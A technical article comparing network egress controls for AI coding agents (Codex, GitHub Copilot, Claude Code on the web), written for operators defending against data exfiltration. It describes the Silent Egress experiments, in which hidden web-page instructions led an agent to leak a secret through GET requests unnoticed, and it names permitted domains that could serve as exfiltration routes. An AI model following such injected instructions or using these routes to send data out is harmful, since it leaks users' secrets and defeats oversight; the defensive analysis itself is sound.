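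A developer who needs internet access can choose the preset list "Common dependencies", which includes GitHub but not the server in the example. Either the list or the restriction on HTTP methods would stop this particular upload on its own. OpenAI also advises reviewing the agent's work log, where a developer may find a leak, but only after the data has been sent.

### What a limit on HTTP methods achieves

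A developer can limit Codex to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. HEAD works like GET but fetches only the headers, and OPTIONS returns the methods a server accepts. This limit blocks all other methods, including POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, and so blocks the ordinary ways of uploading a file or publishing a package.

The limit on HTTP methods is most useful when the policy also restricts domains. Without the method limit, the agent could publish stolen code as a new package on a permitted registry, where anyone could download it. With the limit, the agent can still put data in the address of a GET request, but the data ends up in the registry's private logs, which a stranger can't normally read. If the policy permits every domain, the method limit does little, because the attacker can run the receiving server and read its logs.

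Combining the domain list with a limit on HTTP methods still leaves gaps. Willison counted 71 domains in the preset list at launch and thought any of them might offer an unexpected way out, so he considered the advice to limit methods wise. That limit also blocks some legitimate work, because a request's HTTP method only roughly indicates what the request does. For example, Git's usual HTTPS protocol uses POST even when it downloads a repository.

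The limit on methods requires TLS inspection to work over HTTPS, as does any rule about individual requests. Docs.rs' *zerobox-network-proxy 0.3.1* documents a repackaged copy of the proxy OpenAI wrote for Codex. In the mode that limits methods, the proxy decrypts HTTPS traffic to check each request. If inspection is unavailable, it refuses all HTTPS connections, which is safer than letting unchecked requests through.

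A proxy that can read the full address can apply stricter rules than a domain list. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes one such rule for ChatGPT. An independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, records addresses it finds on the public web. ChatGPT automatically opens only addresses that exactly match one in this record, since an address that was already public is unlikely to contain one user's private data. For any other address, ChatGPT tries a different site or warns the user. The rule works better for reading published documentation than for running software tests, which often generate a new address for each request to a service.

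*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) instead uses a language model to judge whether a file operation or network request is necessary and safe for the task, unless a preset rule or an earlier decision already covers it. It could therefore let an agent download a library it discovers it needs partway through a task, without leaving the package registry open permanently. In a test of 340 attacks, including destructive commands and data theft, it reduced the share that succeeded from 99.41% with no control to 10.59%, and the agent solved about as many ordinary tasks as before. A closed network, however, stops uploads without depending on a model's judgment.

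### The Silent Egress experiments

The best evidence here that a GET request can carry stolen data comes from *Silent Egress*, by Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026). They built an agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and gave it a made-up secret. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page that contained hidden instructions to send the secret to another server.

The experiment varied where the instructions were on the page (title, metadata, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instructions asked for one request or four that each carried a piece of the secret. This gave 16 configurations, each run 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

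The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. When the instructions asked for a single request, the agent made it in at least 96.7% of runs in every configuration. Splitting the secret made the instructions harder to follow and lowered the rate to between 60% and 90%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary the user received showed no sign of the leak. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

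Lan and colleagues also tested defenses, with 30 runs each, on one configuration in which the undefended agent always leaked data.

| Defense | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allow list | 100% | 0% |
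| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

The allow list produced the clearest result, since the model tried to send the secret every time and the list blocked each attempt. It was an easy test, though, because the list had four domains and the attacker's server was plainly not among them. The experiment did not test whether the secret could leak through a permitted domain that accepts data from strangers.

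The table overstates how well the last two filters work. With the filter for random-looking strings on, the agent made no attempts, so the filter had nothing to block. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such strings when the filter is active, but they describe the filter as a check on outgoing addresses, and it's unclear how the model would have known about it.

The study didn't test restricting HTTP methods. Its example instructions put the secret in the URL of a web request, so a rule that allowed only GET requests, but to any domain, would probably not have helped.

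The 88% figure is a poor estimate for Codex or any other leading agent. The researchers deliberately made the attack easy by putting the secret directly in the model's context and using almost no system prompt, and they tested only one small model. They argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The tests in which three Claude models resisted all 720 injection attempts suggest the opposite, although those models also had an automated check. The finding that a user can't detect a leak by reading the agent's answer is more likely to apply to leading agents.

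### Codex on the developer's own machine

The local version has no separate setup phase because it works in whatever environment the developer already has. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can by default write in the workspace (the project directory and temporary directories) but have no network access, and Codex asks for approval when a command needs the network. Some directories inside the workspace stay read-only, including those that hold git's data and Codex's own settings. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, says that Codex can read files almost anywhere by default. The cloud credential file is therefore readable, as it is in Claude Code's sandbox, and the closed network protects it from being sent out.

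Two settings control the network, and it's easy to turn on only one. `network_access` determines whether commands can use the network at all, and `network_proxy` determines whether a domain policy applies to them.

| `network_access` | `network_proxy` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On or off | No network |
| On | Off | Unrestricted access |
| On | On | Only the domains the developer has allowed |

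A developer who turns on `network_access` for one download opens every destination. Turning on the proxy as well blocks every destination by default, because an empty domain list permits nothing.

When Codex runs locally, its web search tool by default returns cached results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This lets the agent look up documentation without giving its commands network access. The results can still contain hidden instructions and may be out of date. A developer can switch to live search, which is the default when Codex runs with full access.

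Codex also has a newer system, still in beta, that sets file and network rules in one named profile. One example in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets commands edit the project and connect to a few domains, but prevents them from reading files ending in `.env`, where developers often keep credentials. This reduces both the secrets commands can read and the destinations they can reach. OpenAI cautions that the domain rules don't establish whether a permitted destination is trustworthy.

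Wiesen, an engineer on the Windows version, wanted a sandbox that didn't need administrator rights. His first prototype limited file writes more reliably than network access. Windows could check each write against an identity that belonged only to the sandbox. To block network access, the prototype relied on environment variables and substitute programs that made common tools fail. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because a program could ignore the variables and open its own connection.

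Windows Firewall could enforce a block, but it couldn't target only the sandboxed commands while they ran under the developer's own account. A rule against Python, for example, would have blocked network access for all of the developer's Python programs. The redesigned sandbox runs commands under a separate Windows account, and the firewall blocks all outbound traffic from that account. Creating the account and the rules requires administrator rights once, at setup. The version that doesn't need those rights remains as a fallback with weaker network isolation, so a company that relies on the network limit should check which version its developers have.

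### OpenAI's own network policy and logs

In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) describes a network policy for its own employees' agents that allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The published sample policy allows OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft login page, blocks a public site for sharing text, and limits web search to the cache. Administrators set these requirements, and employees can't override them.

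This is looser than default deny, since an approval can open a new domain. OpenAI uses an automated reviewer for some of these approvals, and the reviewer can allow a high-risk action if the user has clearly authorized it. The company also lets certain commands, such as those that display GitHub pull requests, run outside the sandbox without approval. These commands are meant only to read, but they can bring in text that strangers wrote.

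OpenAI combines the policy with logs of the user's request, the tools the agent used, the approvals and each connection the proxy allowed or refused. The other entries help explain why the agent attempted a connection. When security software flags unusual behavior, an AI system examines these logs and passes its analysis to the security team. Other organizations have to turn on log export themselves, and Codex omits the text of prompts unless they choose to include it, because prompts can contain source code and other sensitive data.

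Logs address the problem that *Silent Egress* found with judging an agent by its final answer, but detection is harder in practice than in that experiment. Lan and colleagues reported no false alarms because they knew which server belonged to the attacker and counted only requests to it. A security team must find one bad request among thousands of downloads, often without knowing its destination. OpenAI says it tracks how often the network sandbox blocks a connection or triggers an approval request, but it hasn't published the numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much the policy interrupts ordinary work or how many leaks it has stopped.

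## What GitHub Copilot's firewall lets through for software builds

GitHub Copilot's cloud agent has network access while it works, but a firewall restricts it to an allow list. GitHub supplies a recommended list meant to cover ordinary software builds. The list is long because even a small build contacts more hosts than you would expect from its commands.

### From two commands to nine hosts

Suppose the web service has a Python script for reports alongside its JavaScript code, and each needs one new dependency:

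```
pip install psycopg2
npm install express
```

The first package connects Python programs to PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The second is a framework for web servers.

pip, Python's package installer, starts at pypi.org, the index of the PyPI registry, where it learns which versions exist and where their files are. The files are on a different host, files.pythonhosted.org. If an operator permits only pypi.org, pip finds the package and then fails to download it.

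The hosts needed to install Python packages used to be much harder to list, because PyPI let projects keep their files on their own servers and an installation could contact almost any host. Python's *PEP 470*, the proposal that ended the practice, describes how it confused users, who often had to run the same command three times, adding another option each time, before the installation worked. The change also makes egress policies easier to write, because two hosts now serve all of PyPI.

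On Linux, psycopg2 comes as source code, so pip has to compile it, which requires PostgreSQL's client library. On Ubuntu, the package manager, apt, downloads that library from archive.ubuntu.com and checks security.ubuntu.com for security updates. *CI EGRESS ALLOWLIST*, one software project's list of the hosts its automated builds contact, includes both hosts on port 80, which is for unencrypted HTTP. apt uses signatures to detect altered packages, so it doesn't need encryption for that. But a sandbox that permits only port 443 would block these downloads even if both hosts were on its list.

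npm asks registry.npmjs.org for a package's metadata, which includes a checksum and the address of the package file. GitLab's documentation of its own npm registry shows the format. The public registry keeps metadata and files on the same host, so Express and everything it depends on normally need just one entry. A private registry's metadata can point somewhere else.

A project can also install a dependency directly from a code host, often to get an unreleased fix. For a package on GitHub, npm looks up the commit on github.com and may download an archive from codeload.github.com. Some packages also run an installation script that fetches a compiled program from another host.

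Finally, some tools check whether a certificate authority has revoked a site's certificate. They either query the authority's server, at an address such as ocsp.digicert.com, or download its list of revoked certificates. The hosts they contact depend on which authority each site uses, and many tools skip this check.

| What the build needs | Hosts |
|---|---|
| Python package index | pypi.org |
| Python package files | files.pythonhosted.org |
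| JavaScript metadata and files | registry.npmjs.org |
| A dependency taken from GitHub | github.com, codeload.github.com |
| Operating system packages | archive.ubuntu.com, security.ubuntu.com |
| Certificate checks (DigiCert as an example) | ocsp.digicert.com, crl3.digicert.com |

Only the two Python hosts and the npm registry are certain to be needed. Whether the other six are needed depends on the machine and on how each package's author distributes it, so developers tend to discover them when an installation fails. npm's lockfile helps a little because it records the address of every package file, but it doesn't record what an installation script will download.

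### What Copilot's firewall permits

Copilot's cloud agent runs in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds and tests. According to GitHub's guide to the firewall, it always allows the hosts Copilot needs to work with GitHub itself. The recommended list, also on by default, adds the hosts for downloading dependencies. GitHub's *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of its allow list reference, has 216 entries for the agent:

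| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Registries and tools for 12 programming languages | 111 |
| Linux packages | 26 |
| Certificate authorities | 23 |
| Storage for files that GitHub Actions jobs produce | 20 |
| Container registries, which distribute ready-made software images | 11 |
| Other GitHub content and services | 10 |
| Everything else, including browsers for automated testing | 15 |

Eight of the nine hosts in the example are on the recommended list. The exception is github.com, which may be among the hosts the firewall always allows, but GitHub's guide doesn't name those.

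When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request (the proposed change it submits for review) that lists the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The command is as useful as the address for deciding how to respond. A blocked download during `pip install` probably means the allowlist is missing a host. A blocked upload from a test script deserves an investigation.

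The firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, not MCP servers or the developer's setup steps, and it works only inside the GitHub Actions environment. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it, and its guide says the firewall "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution". For agents on a developer's own machine, GitHub (2026) released a separate sandbox in October, with its own limits on files, network access and credentials.

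Because setup steps are exempt from the firewall, a developer can install known dependencies there and then turn off the recommended list, an option GitHub added in July 2025. The firewall then lets the agent reach only the hosts Copilot itself needs and any the developer has added, which is close to how Codex works by default. A tampered package installed during setup would still run its installation script outside the firewall.

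Repository administrators originally controlled all of these settings. In April 2026, GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* announced that an organization could force the firewall and the recommended list on or off for all its repositories, add its own entries and forbid repositories from adding theirs. By default each repository still decides, so its administrator can turn the firewall off unless the organization has locked the setting. An organization's entries combine with the repository's, and a repository can't delete them, so if the organization centrally allows a new host for one team, every other team's agents can reach it too.

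### Domain rules and URL rules

Copilot's custom list accepts two kinds of entry. A domain rule permits a domain and all its subdomains. A URL rule permits one host, one scheme (such as HTTPS) and one path, along with everything below that path. GitHub illustrates them with a fictional company's package server, using the entries `packages.contoso.corp` and `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/`:

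| Address requested | Domain rule | URL rule |
|---|---|---|
| https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/tags/latest | Allowed | Allowed |
| https://packages.contoso.corp/project-2 | Allowed | Blocked |
| https://prod.packages.contoso.corp | Allowed | Blocked |
| https://artifacts.contoso.corp | Blocked | Blocked |

The domain rule is easier to maintain because it keeps working when the company moves its files to a new subdomain. The URL rule can prevent an agent on one project from reaching another project's packages. But it doesn't distinguish downloads from uploads, and GitHub's guide doesn't describe a limit on HTTP methods like the one in Codex.

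A URL rule is practical only if the host groups related files under a common path. The npm registry puts each package under its own name, so a rule could permit a single package. PyPI's file host derives each path from a hash of the file, so no short rule covers all versions of one package.

Six of the 216 recommended entries include a path. Four of these are on storage.googleapis.com, where any Google Cloud customer can store files. Permitting the whole host would let the agent send data to a stranger's storage area. The list instead permits only the storage areas for Dart packages, Dart's own releases, Go modules and a version of Chrome made for testing. Another of the six, for a folder of certificate data on www.microsoft.com, is redundant because the list also permits that whole domain.

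In the custom list of Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, `api.example.com` permits only that domain, and developers must add a leading dot to include subdomains, according to Kiro's documentation. Copilot includes subdomains without the dot, so an operator who copies a working list from Kiro to Copilot would permit every subdomain without noticing.

### Codex's preset has fewer entries but opens more

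Codex's "Common dependencies" preset has 71 entries, about a third as many as Copilot's list. OpenAI describes them as popular domains for source control, package management and other development needs.

Few of them are the exact addresses from which build tools download. The preset has pythonhosted.org, for example, while PyPI's files are on files.pythonhosted.org. OpenAI's guide doesn't explain how the entries match, but the preset would be of little use unless each one covered its subdomains. Some entries then open a great deal:

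| Entry in Codex's preset | Addresses under it on Copilot's list | What else the entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| google.com | maven.google.com, packages.cloud.google.com | Google's search, documents and online forms |
| azure.com | pkgs.dev.azure.com | Servers that any customer of Microsoft's cloud can set up |
| github.com | Nine narrower addresses, including codeload.github.com and four package registries | Every public repository, and the pages where users post code and comments |

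A build that needs one Java library from Google uses a single address under google.com, but the whole domain also includes services designed to collect information from the public. *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a guide for operators by the security firm PromptArmor, points out that whoever creates an online form receives what other people submit to it. Google's trustworthiness is no protection, because the form belongs to one of its users.

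azure.com has a similar problem. Customers can give their own servers names under it, so a rule for the parent domain can match a machine that a stranger controls. PromptArmor recommends permitting the exact name of the service the agent needs. A narrower domain rule doesn't solve the problem for github.com, which handles uploads as well as downloads.

Copilot's list avoids the first two of these domains by naming more specific hosts, so it has three times as many entries. The length of a list is therefore a poor guide to how much it permits. Each list also has entries the other lacks. Only Copilot's includes download.pytorch.org, for a popular machine learning library, and only Codex's includes hex.pm, the registry for the Elixir language, and three code hosts besides GitHub. Codex's optional limit on HTTP methods partly offsets the breadth of its preset.

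As of October 2026, Kiro's "Common dependencies" level has the same 71 entries as Codex's, plus aws.amazon.com and amazonaws.com. Amazon's cloud customers store files under amazonaws.com, so PromptArmor's warning about parent domains applies to that domain too.

Long lists also keep old entries. Both Copilot's and Codex's still include an address for RubyForge, a Ruby project site that closed in 2014. This is harmless as long as someone responsible keeps the domain. If its registration lapsed, whoever bought it would control a destination that thousands of agents may contact.

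### Naming the languages a project uses

GitHub takes a different approach in Agentic Workflows, its tool for running coding agents automatically in GitHub Actions. A maintainer writes the task in plain English in a text file, and the tool turns the file into an ordinary Actions workflow (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). The tool came out of preview on October 28, 2026.

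The same file states which parts of the internet the task needs. For the web service, the maintainer would write:

```
network:
  allowed:
    - defaults
    - python
    - node
```

Each word is an ecosystem identifier, which stands for a GitHub-maintained set of domains. `python` covers PyPI and conda, another Python package system, and `node` covers npm and its alternatives. According to GitHub's *Network Permissions*, a workflow with no network entry gets only `defaults`, which includes certificate authorities, Ubuntu and some common package mirrors. That isn't enough to install a Python or JavaScript library, so a maintainer who forgets an identifier gets a failed build and adds it. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this kind of mistake because people notice it.

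Choosing the identifiers takes little research. GitHub's *Network Access Configuration* (2026), a reference written for agents that create these workflows, lists 36 identifiers and matches them to project files. A project with a `package.json` needs `node`, and one with a `requirements.txt` needs `python`. If someone writes `npm` instead of `node`, the firewall treats it as a domain name that matches no real host, so this mistake also blocks traffic.

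A workflow can also block domains or whole ecosystems, and a block overrides any permission. Copilot's custom list has no equivalent. The network entry also applies to the agent's written output. The tool replaces links to unlisted domains with "(redacted)" so that clicking a link can't send data to a stranger. Operators who need rules for URL paths can turn on TLS inspection.

Identifiers are less precise than individual hostnames. A maintainer who adds `python` to allow two PyPI hosts also allows conda's. The `chrome` identifier covers every subdomain of googleapis.com, including all of the storage host that Copilot's recommended list restricts to four areas. GitHub still prefers identifiers to individual domains, mainly because they are easier to maintain, but its documentation is inconsistent about how strictly it enforces this preference. GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide* says the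 default strict mode rejects `pypi.org` and any custom domain, while GitHub's reference page says strict mode accepts both and warns only about `pypi.org`.

GitHub's own writers have had trouble with the matching rules. A contributor proposed a reference for agents that incorrectly described `github.com` as not covering `api.github.com`, and an automated review comment pointed out the error. Readers of the original text would have believed the policy allowed fewer domains than it did.

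### Generous defaults or a list for each project

The best argument for a generous default is that people turn off protections that break their work. Copilot's firewall can be turned off, and Codex offers an "All (unrestricted)" option beside its preset. If a strict list breaks one build in five and the developer responds by allowing everything, the agent ends up with more access than a generous list would have given it. The Codex user who allowed every domain did so because nobody could list the packages beforehand. Neither GitHub nor OpenAI documents how many users allow everything, so it's hard to know how generous a default has to be to prevent it.

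Vendors are also better placed than most developers to keep track of hosts. OpenAI says that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error" and promises to update its preset as tools change. A developer who leaves out files.pythonhosted.org can identify the omission from the error message, but other failures are more misleading. In *Codex internet access not working*, a user had allowed the preset, an OpenAI address and every HTTP method, and the agent's requests still failed. A developer who blames the allowlist for a failure like that may keep adding domains without fixing the problem.

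A universal list, by contrast, lets each project reach the hosts that all the others need. The web service uses Python and JavaScript, which account for 30 of the 111 language entries on Copilot's list. Its build doesn't need the other 81, which serve ten languages the project doesn't contain. Many of those 81 belong to registries where anyone with an account can publish.

Removing them helps less than one might expect from these numbers. The web service needs the npm registry, which accepts packages from the public, so at least one destination for stolen data remains. A shorter list also doesn't make the permitted packages safe. In October, GitHub began previewing a separate package firewall that checks downloads for known malware and can hold back new releases for a set period (GitHub, 2026).

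A project list makes unexpected requests easier to notice. If an agent working on a Python project contacts a Ruby registry, a project list blocks the request and leaves a record that someone can investigate, whereas a universal list lets it through with nothing to distinguish it from other requests.

A program can do much of the tedious work of writing such a list. NVIDIA's *AICR build/CI registry egress* describes an inventory that a script generates from one project's build files. A check in the project's automated builds compares its 26 entries with a list that designated people must approve. The inventory also records the direction of traffic. Only one entry, a container registry, involves uploads, so a policy could limit the other 25 to downloads. NVIDIA calls the inventory "a floor, not a ceiling" because the script misses addresses that other scripts assemble while running.

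Watching real traffic can fill some of those gaps. GitHub (2026) announced in March that it was building a firewall for the machines that run GitHub Actions, which until then had unrestricted outbound access. Operators would record every request and the command that made it, then use the record to write an allow list before blocking anything. This works well for builds that do the same thing every time, but an agent may need a host next week that it has never contacted. If an attack happens while the firewall is only recording, the attacker's server could also end up on the list.

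For most projects, naming the languages is the better default because it removes the hosts of every unused language, and the vendor still keeps the addresses current. OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, the Chinese edition of its Codex guide, similarly recommends starting from the preset and narrowing it. However, the settings it describes can only add domains to the preset, so a developer who wants to remove google.com has to start with the empty list and copy over the entries the project needs.

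Someone has to review additions to the allowlist to keep it narrow. The log analysis in Agentic Workflows matches each blocked host to an identifier and suggests adding it, such as `node` after a blocked request to registry.npmjs.org. This is convenient if the project contains JavaScript, but if it doesn't, the operator should find out which command made the request before permitting the host.

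## How Claude Code on the web narrows access to a code host

A code host is the hardest entry on an allow list to restrict because an agent has to read from it and usually write to it too. An operator can limit a package registry to downloads without breaking a build. But an agent that repairs the failing test in the web service has to fetch the repository and push a branch so the developer can review the change. Anyone with an account can also create a repository, open an issue or post a comment on the same domain, and an outsider can collect data from any of these. In its October 2025 documentation for Claude Code's local sandbox, Anthropic warned that permitting a broad domain such as github.com may allow exfiltration. Docker gives the same warning about its own agent sandboxes.

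Claude Code on the web, the cloud version of Anthropic's agent, sends GitHub traffic through a separate proxy that allows only certain operations on certain repositories, instead of relying on a domain rule.

### Two attacks that published stolen data on GitHub

On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx to npm. Nx is a build tool with about 6 million weekly installs. Strumpflohner reports in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack, that the packages stayed up for four hours. The packages' installation script searched the machine for credentials, then used GitHub's command-line tool to upload them to a new public repository in the victim's account. A network policy that permitted github.com would have allowed this upload.

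*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that over 1,700 users had secrets leaked this way. GitGuardian (2025), which scans public code for credentials, found 2,349 distinct secrets, about half of them still valid when it checked. GitHub disabled the repositories the next morning. Wiz's earlier post, *s1ngularity*, estimates that they had been exposed for around eight hours, long enough for the attackers and others to download them.

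Wiz thinks the attackers chose GitHub so they wouldn't have to set up a server that investigators could trace. They had stolen Nx's publishing token using webhook.site, which records requests sent to a temporary address. But that site limits anonymous users to 100 records, too few for so many victims.

The script uploaded data only if it could create a repository with the victim's GitHub login. Wiz believes that an unknown number of other users ran the malware, which collected their secrets on disk but never sent them. The lack of a usable credential, rather than a domain rule, protected these users. An attacker could supply another credential, so removing the victim's is only a partial defense.

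From August 28, an attacker used the stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub had taken down the repositories that exposed them.

The second attack, Shai-Hulud, was a worm that stole npm tokens and used them to publish infected versions of the victims' packages. GitHub learned of it on September 14, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). Two days later, Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages. A week after that, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, put the number at over 500. The worm sent credentials to an outside address and published them in a GitHub repository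 named "Shai-Hulud".

CISA advised organizations to block webhook.site. Blocking it is easy because few builds need it, but this leaves the GitHub route open, and most software teams can't block GitHub.

The number of packages is a poor guide to how much data the worm published on GitHub. ramimac.me's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) lists only 36 confirmed repositories named Shai-Hulud as of September 19, not counting a separate group labeled "Migration". A later wave in November relied on GitHub much more. According to GitGuardian, the first wave sent secrets from automated builds to an outside address that soon hit its request limit, while the November wave sent them straight to GitHub repositories. Techzine's *Shai-Hulud 2.0's impact appears vast as NPM ecosystem struggles to cope* reports Wiz's estimate that about 400,000 raw secrets were stolen.

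Neither attack depended on hijacking a coding agent, but an agent that runs `npm install` starts the same installation scripts with whatever access its sandbox allows.

### How the proxy handles a push

Each cloud session runs in a new virtual machine on Anthropic's servers, with a clone of the repository. The developer connects a GitHub account beforehand, and Anthropic keeps the real GitHub credential outside the virtual machine. When the agent pushes its repair, four things happen:

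1. Git connects to Anthropic's proxy and presents a short-lived credential that covers only this session.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and checks what the push would change. A push begins with a list of the branches or tags to update, with the old and new commit for each, so the proxy can check these before forwarding anything.
3. If the push passes, the proxy replaces the session credential with the real one and sends the push to GitHub.
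4. GitHub applies its own rules to the connected account and accepts or refuses the push.

The check in the second step has become looser. At launch in October 2025, Anthropic said the proxy ensured that a session pushed only to its configured branch, and *Configure cloud environments* still described that limit in July 2026. By late November, Anthropic's documentation said the proxy lets a session push to any branch but blocks branch deletions and tag pushes. Any tighter limit now depends on the repository's branch protection rules on GitHub, and Anthropic notes that a rule doesn't block the push if the connected account can bypass it. A developer with administrator rights who relied on the proxy to keep the agent off the main branch may therefore have lost that protection.

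The change matters little for exfiltration, because anyone who can read a repository can usually read all its branches. It matters more for code integrity and any automation that runs when the main branch changes.

The agent also uses GitHub's API, for example to read issues and post comments. The GitHub token in the environment variables is only a placeholder, `proxy-injected`, which the proxy replaces with the real credential after a request leaves the virtual machine. But if the developer sets a token as an environment variable, that token enters the virtual machine unchanged, and any command there can read it.

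As with masked credentials in the local sandbox, a malicious program can still misuse the real credential through the proxy during the session. But because the credential stays outside the sandbox, an attacker can't steal it from there and use it days later from another machine, as happened with stolen tokens in the second phase of the Nx attack.

### Permission for an operation instead of a domain

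A domain rule for github.com can't distinguish the developer's repository from an attacker's. A limit on HTTP methods doesn't help much, because git uses POST for both downloads and uploads. A rule for URL paths can single out one repository, but the branch name is inside the body of the request. Anthropic's proxy treats each request as an operation on a particular repository. The developer attaches repositories to a session, and the proxy's rules refer to those:

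| Request | What the proxy does |
|---|---|
| Push a commit to a branch of an attached repository | Forwards it, subject to GitHub's rules |
| Delete a branch or push a tag | Refuses it |
| Read an issue or post a comment in an attached repository | Forwards it |
| Use the API on any other repository | Refuses it |
| Download a source archive of any other repository, even a public one | Refuses it |
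| Use GitHub's GraphQL API | Refuses it |

With a domain rule alone, the number of destinations *d* counts every repository an attacker can create on GitHub. If the proxy works as documented, GitHub adds only the attached repositories that outsiders can read, or none if all the attached repositories are private.

This precision stops some common tools from working normally. GraphQL is an alternative to GitHub's ordinary API in which every request goes to the same address and specifies the data in its body. Anthropic blocks it, probably because this makes it harder to check which repository a request concerns. Some common commands, including `gh pr` and `gh issue`, therefore fail, and the agent has to make the equivalent requests through the ordinary API. GitHub features that exist only in GraphQL are unavailable. Builds can also fail if the web service takes a dependency directly from a GitHub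 repository, because npm may try to download an archive from codeload.github.com, which the proxy refuses unless the developer has attached that repository.

If `npm install` had fetched a malicious Nx package in such a session, the package's script would have found GitHub's preinstalled command-line tool and the placeholder instead of a token. It would then have tried to create a GitHub repository, as CISA says Shai-Hulud did through GitHub's API. The proxy should block that request because it serves API requests only for attached repositories. Anthropic's description of the proxy doesn't cover this case, so an operator who depends on the block should test it.

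The description also doesn't list which settings the agent may change in an attached repository. Connecting an account without administrator rights is safer, because GitHub itself then blocks changes such as making a private repository public.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, a session can access any repository the connected GitHub account can see, even if the developer installed Anthropic's GitHub app on only a few. A company that wants a firm limit has to restrict the account's access on GitHub.

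### Three network levels, with GitHub outside them

Other traffic follows the network policy of the session's cloud environment, a saved configuration with one of three network levels. The middle level, Limited, has an "Allow package managers" checkbox that adds Anthropic's default list of domains.

| Level | Hosts that programs can reach through the session's network |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Limited, box unchecked | Domains the developer has listed |
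| Limited, box checked (the default) | Those domains and Anthropic's default list |
| Full | Any |

In July, Claude Code on the web had four levels of network access: None, Trusted, Custom and Full. An environment saved as Trusted now appears as Limited with the box checked and still reaches the same hosts.

GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy at every network access level, so an agent with the level set to None can still fetch the project and push its fix. *CLI network requirements*, a setup guide from the code review company CodeRabbit, notes that adding GitHub's domains to the list of allowed domains doesn't loosen the proxy's rules. The list does control access to one GitHub domain, raw.githubusercontent.com, which serves individual files from public repositories.

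Connectors, which give the agent tools from outside services, are also an exception because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. The connection to Anthropic's API stays open too, and Anthropic acknowledges that data may leave through it even when network access is set to None. That setting therefore doesn't guarantee that *d* is zero.

Anthropic now uses the same method for other credentials. In July, cloud environments had no safe place to store secrets. A developer can now save a "network secret", such as an API key, with a list of the hosts that should receive it. A proxy adds the key to requests for those hosts after they leave the virtual machine. Listing a host usually makes it reachable, whatever the network level, so adding a secret can widen outbound access.

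The proxy never attaches these secrets to requests for the main public registries, including npm and PyPI, so an agent can't use them to publish packages there, which is how Shai-Hulud spread. An agent could still publish with an npm token stored in an ordinary environment variable.

Setup scripts get no network secrets, because the proxy starts handling requests only when Claude Code launches. Codex, by contrast, lets setup scripts read stored secrets, which OpenAI removes before the agent starts. Anthropic's approach exposes fewer secrets to a tampered package during setup, but it also prevents setup scripts from using a network secret to log in to a private registry.

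### What can still leave through an attached repository

The proxy checks where a push goes, but none of its documented rules cover file contents. If the web service's repository is public, anything the agent pushes is public too. The session has fewer secrets to leak than the developer's machine because it starts from a fresh clone, without the cloud credential file or the SSH key. It may still have keys in its environment variables, and it has the code of every attached repository.

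Attaching a private repository and a public one to the same session is risky because the agent could copy private code into the public repository with an ordinary push, which the proxy would have no basis to block. Repositories with different audiences are safer in separate sessions.

An agent that pushes a secret by mistake can't delete the branch afterwards, because the proxy refuses deletions. The developer can delete the branch on GitHub, but someone may already have copied the secret. After the Nx attack, GitGuardian advised revoking exposed credentials, because deleting the published copy leaves them valid.

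### Instructions that arrive through GitHub

The repository rules do nothing about prompt injection through issues and review comments, which strangers can write in any public repository that accepts them.

Anthropic's auto-fix feature increases this exposure. It monitors a pull request, and when an automated check fails or a reviewer comments, Claude investigates and may push a fix without a new request from the developer. Claude is supposed to ask first if a comment is ambiguous or if acting on it would significantly change the software's design, but Claude itself judges when either condition applies.

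Even permitted operations can affect systems outside the sandbox. Claude's replies to reviewers appear under the developer's username, and some projects run automation in response to comments. Anthropic advises developers to consider turning off auto-fix in repositories where a comment can trigger infrastructure deployments or privileged operations.

A push can also start automation. The Nx attackers got their npm token from the workflow that published the project's packages. They had obtained a GitHub token with write access to the repository, which they used to add a branch with an altered script and trigger that workflow. The Nx team has since stopped using npm tokens for publishing and requires manual approval for each release. A project that lets an agent push needs similar protection for its workflows, because they run outside the agent's sandbox and may have access to secrets the agent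 never receives.

### Other code hosts on the default list

Anthropic's default allowlist also includes gitlab.com, bitbucket.org and sourceforge.net, but the git proxy covers only GitHub. A developer can upload a copy of a GitLab project to a cloud session, but the session can't push the result back. This hinders the developer more than an attacker, since a malicious program could connect to gitlab.com using its own credential.

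The list also permits every subdomain of amazonaws.com and googleapis.com, where cloud customers can store files. Copilot's recommended list permits only four storage areas on Google's storage host. While Anthropic's default list is on, the GitHub proxy closes only one of several routes for a deliberate leak.

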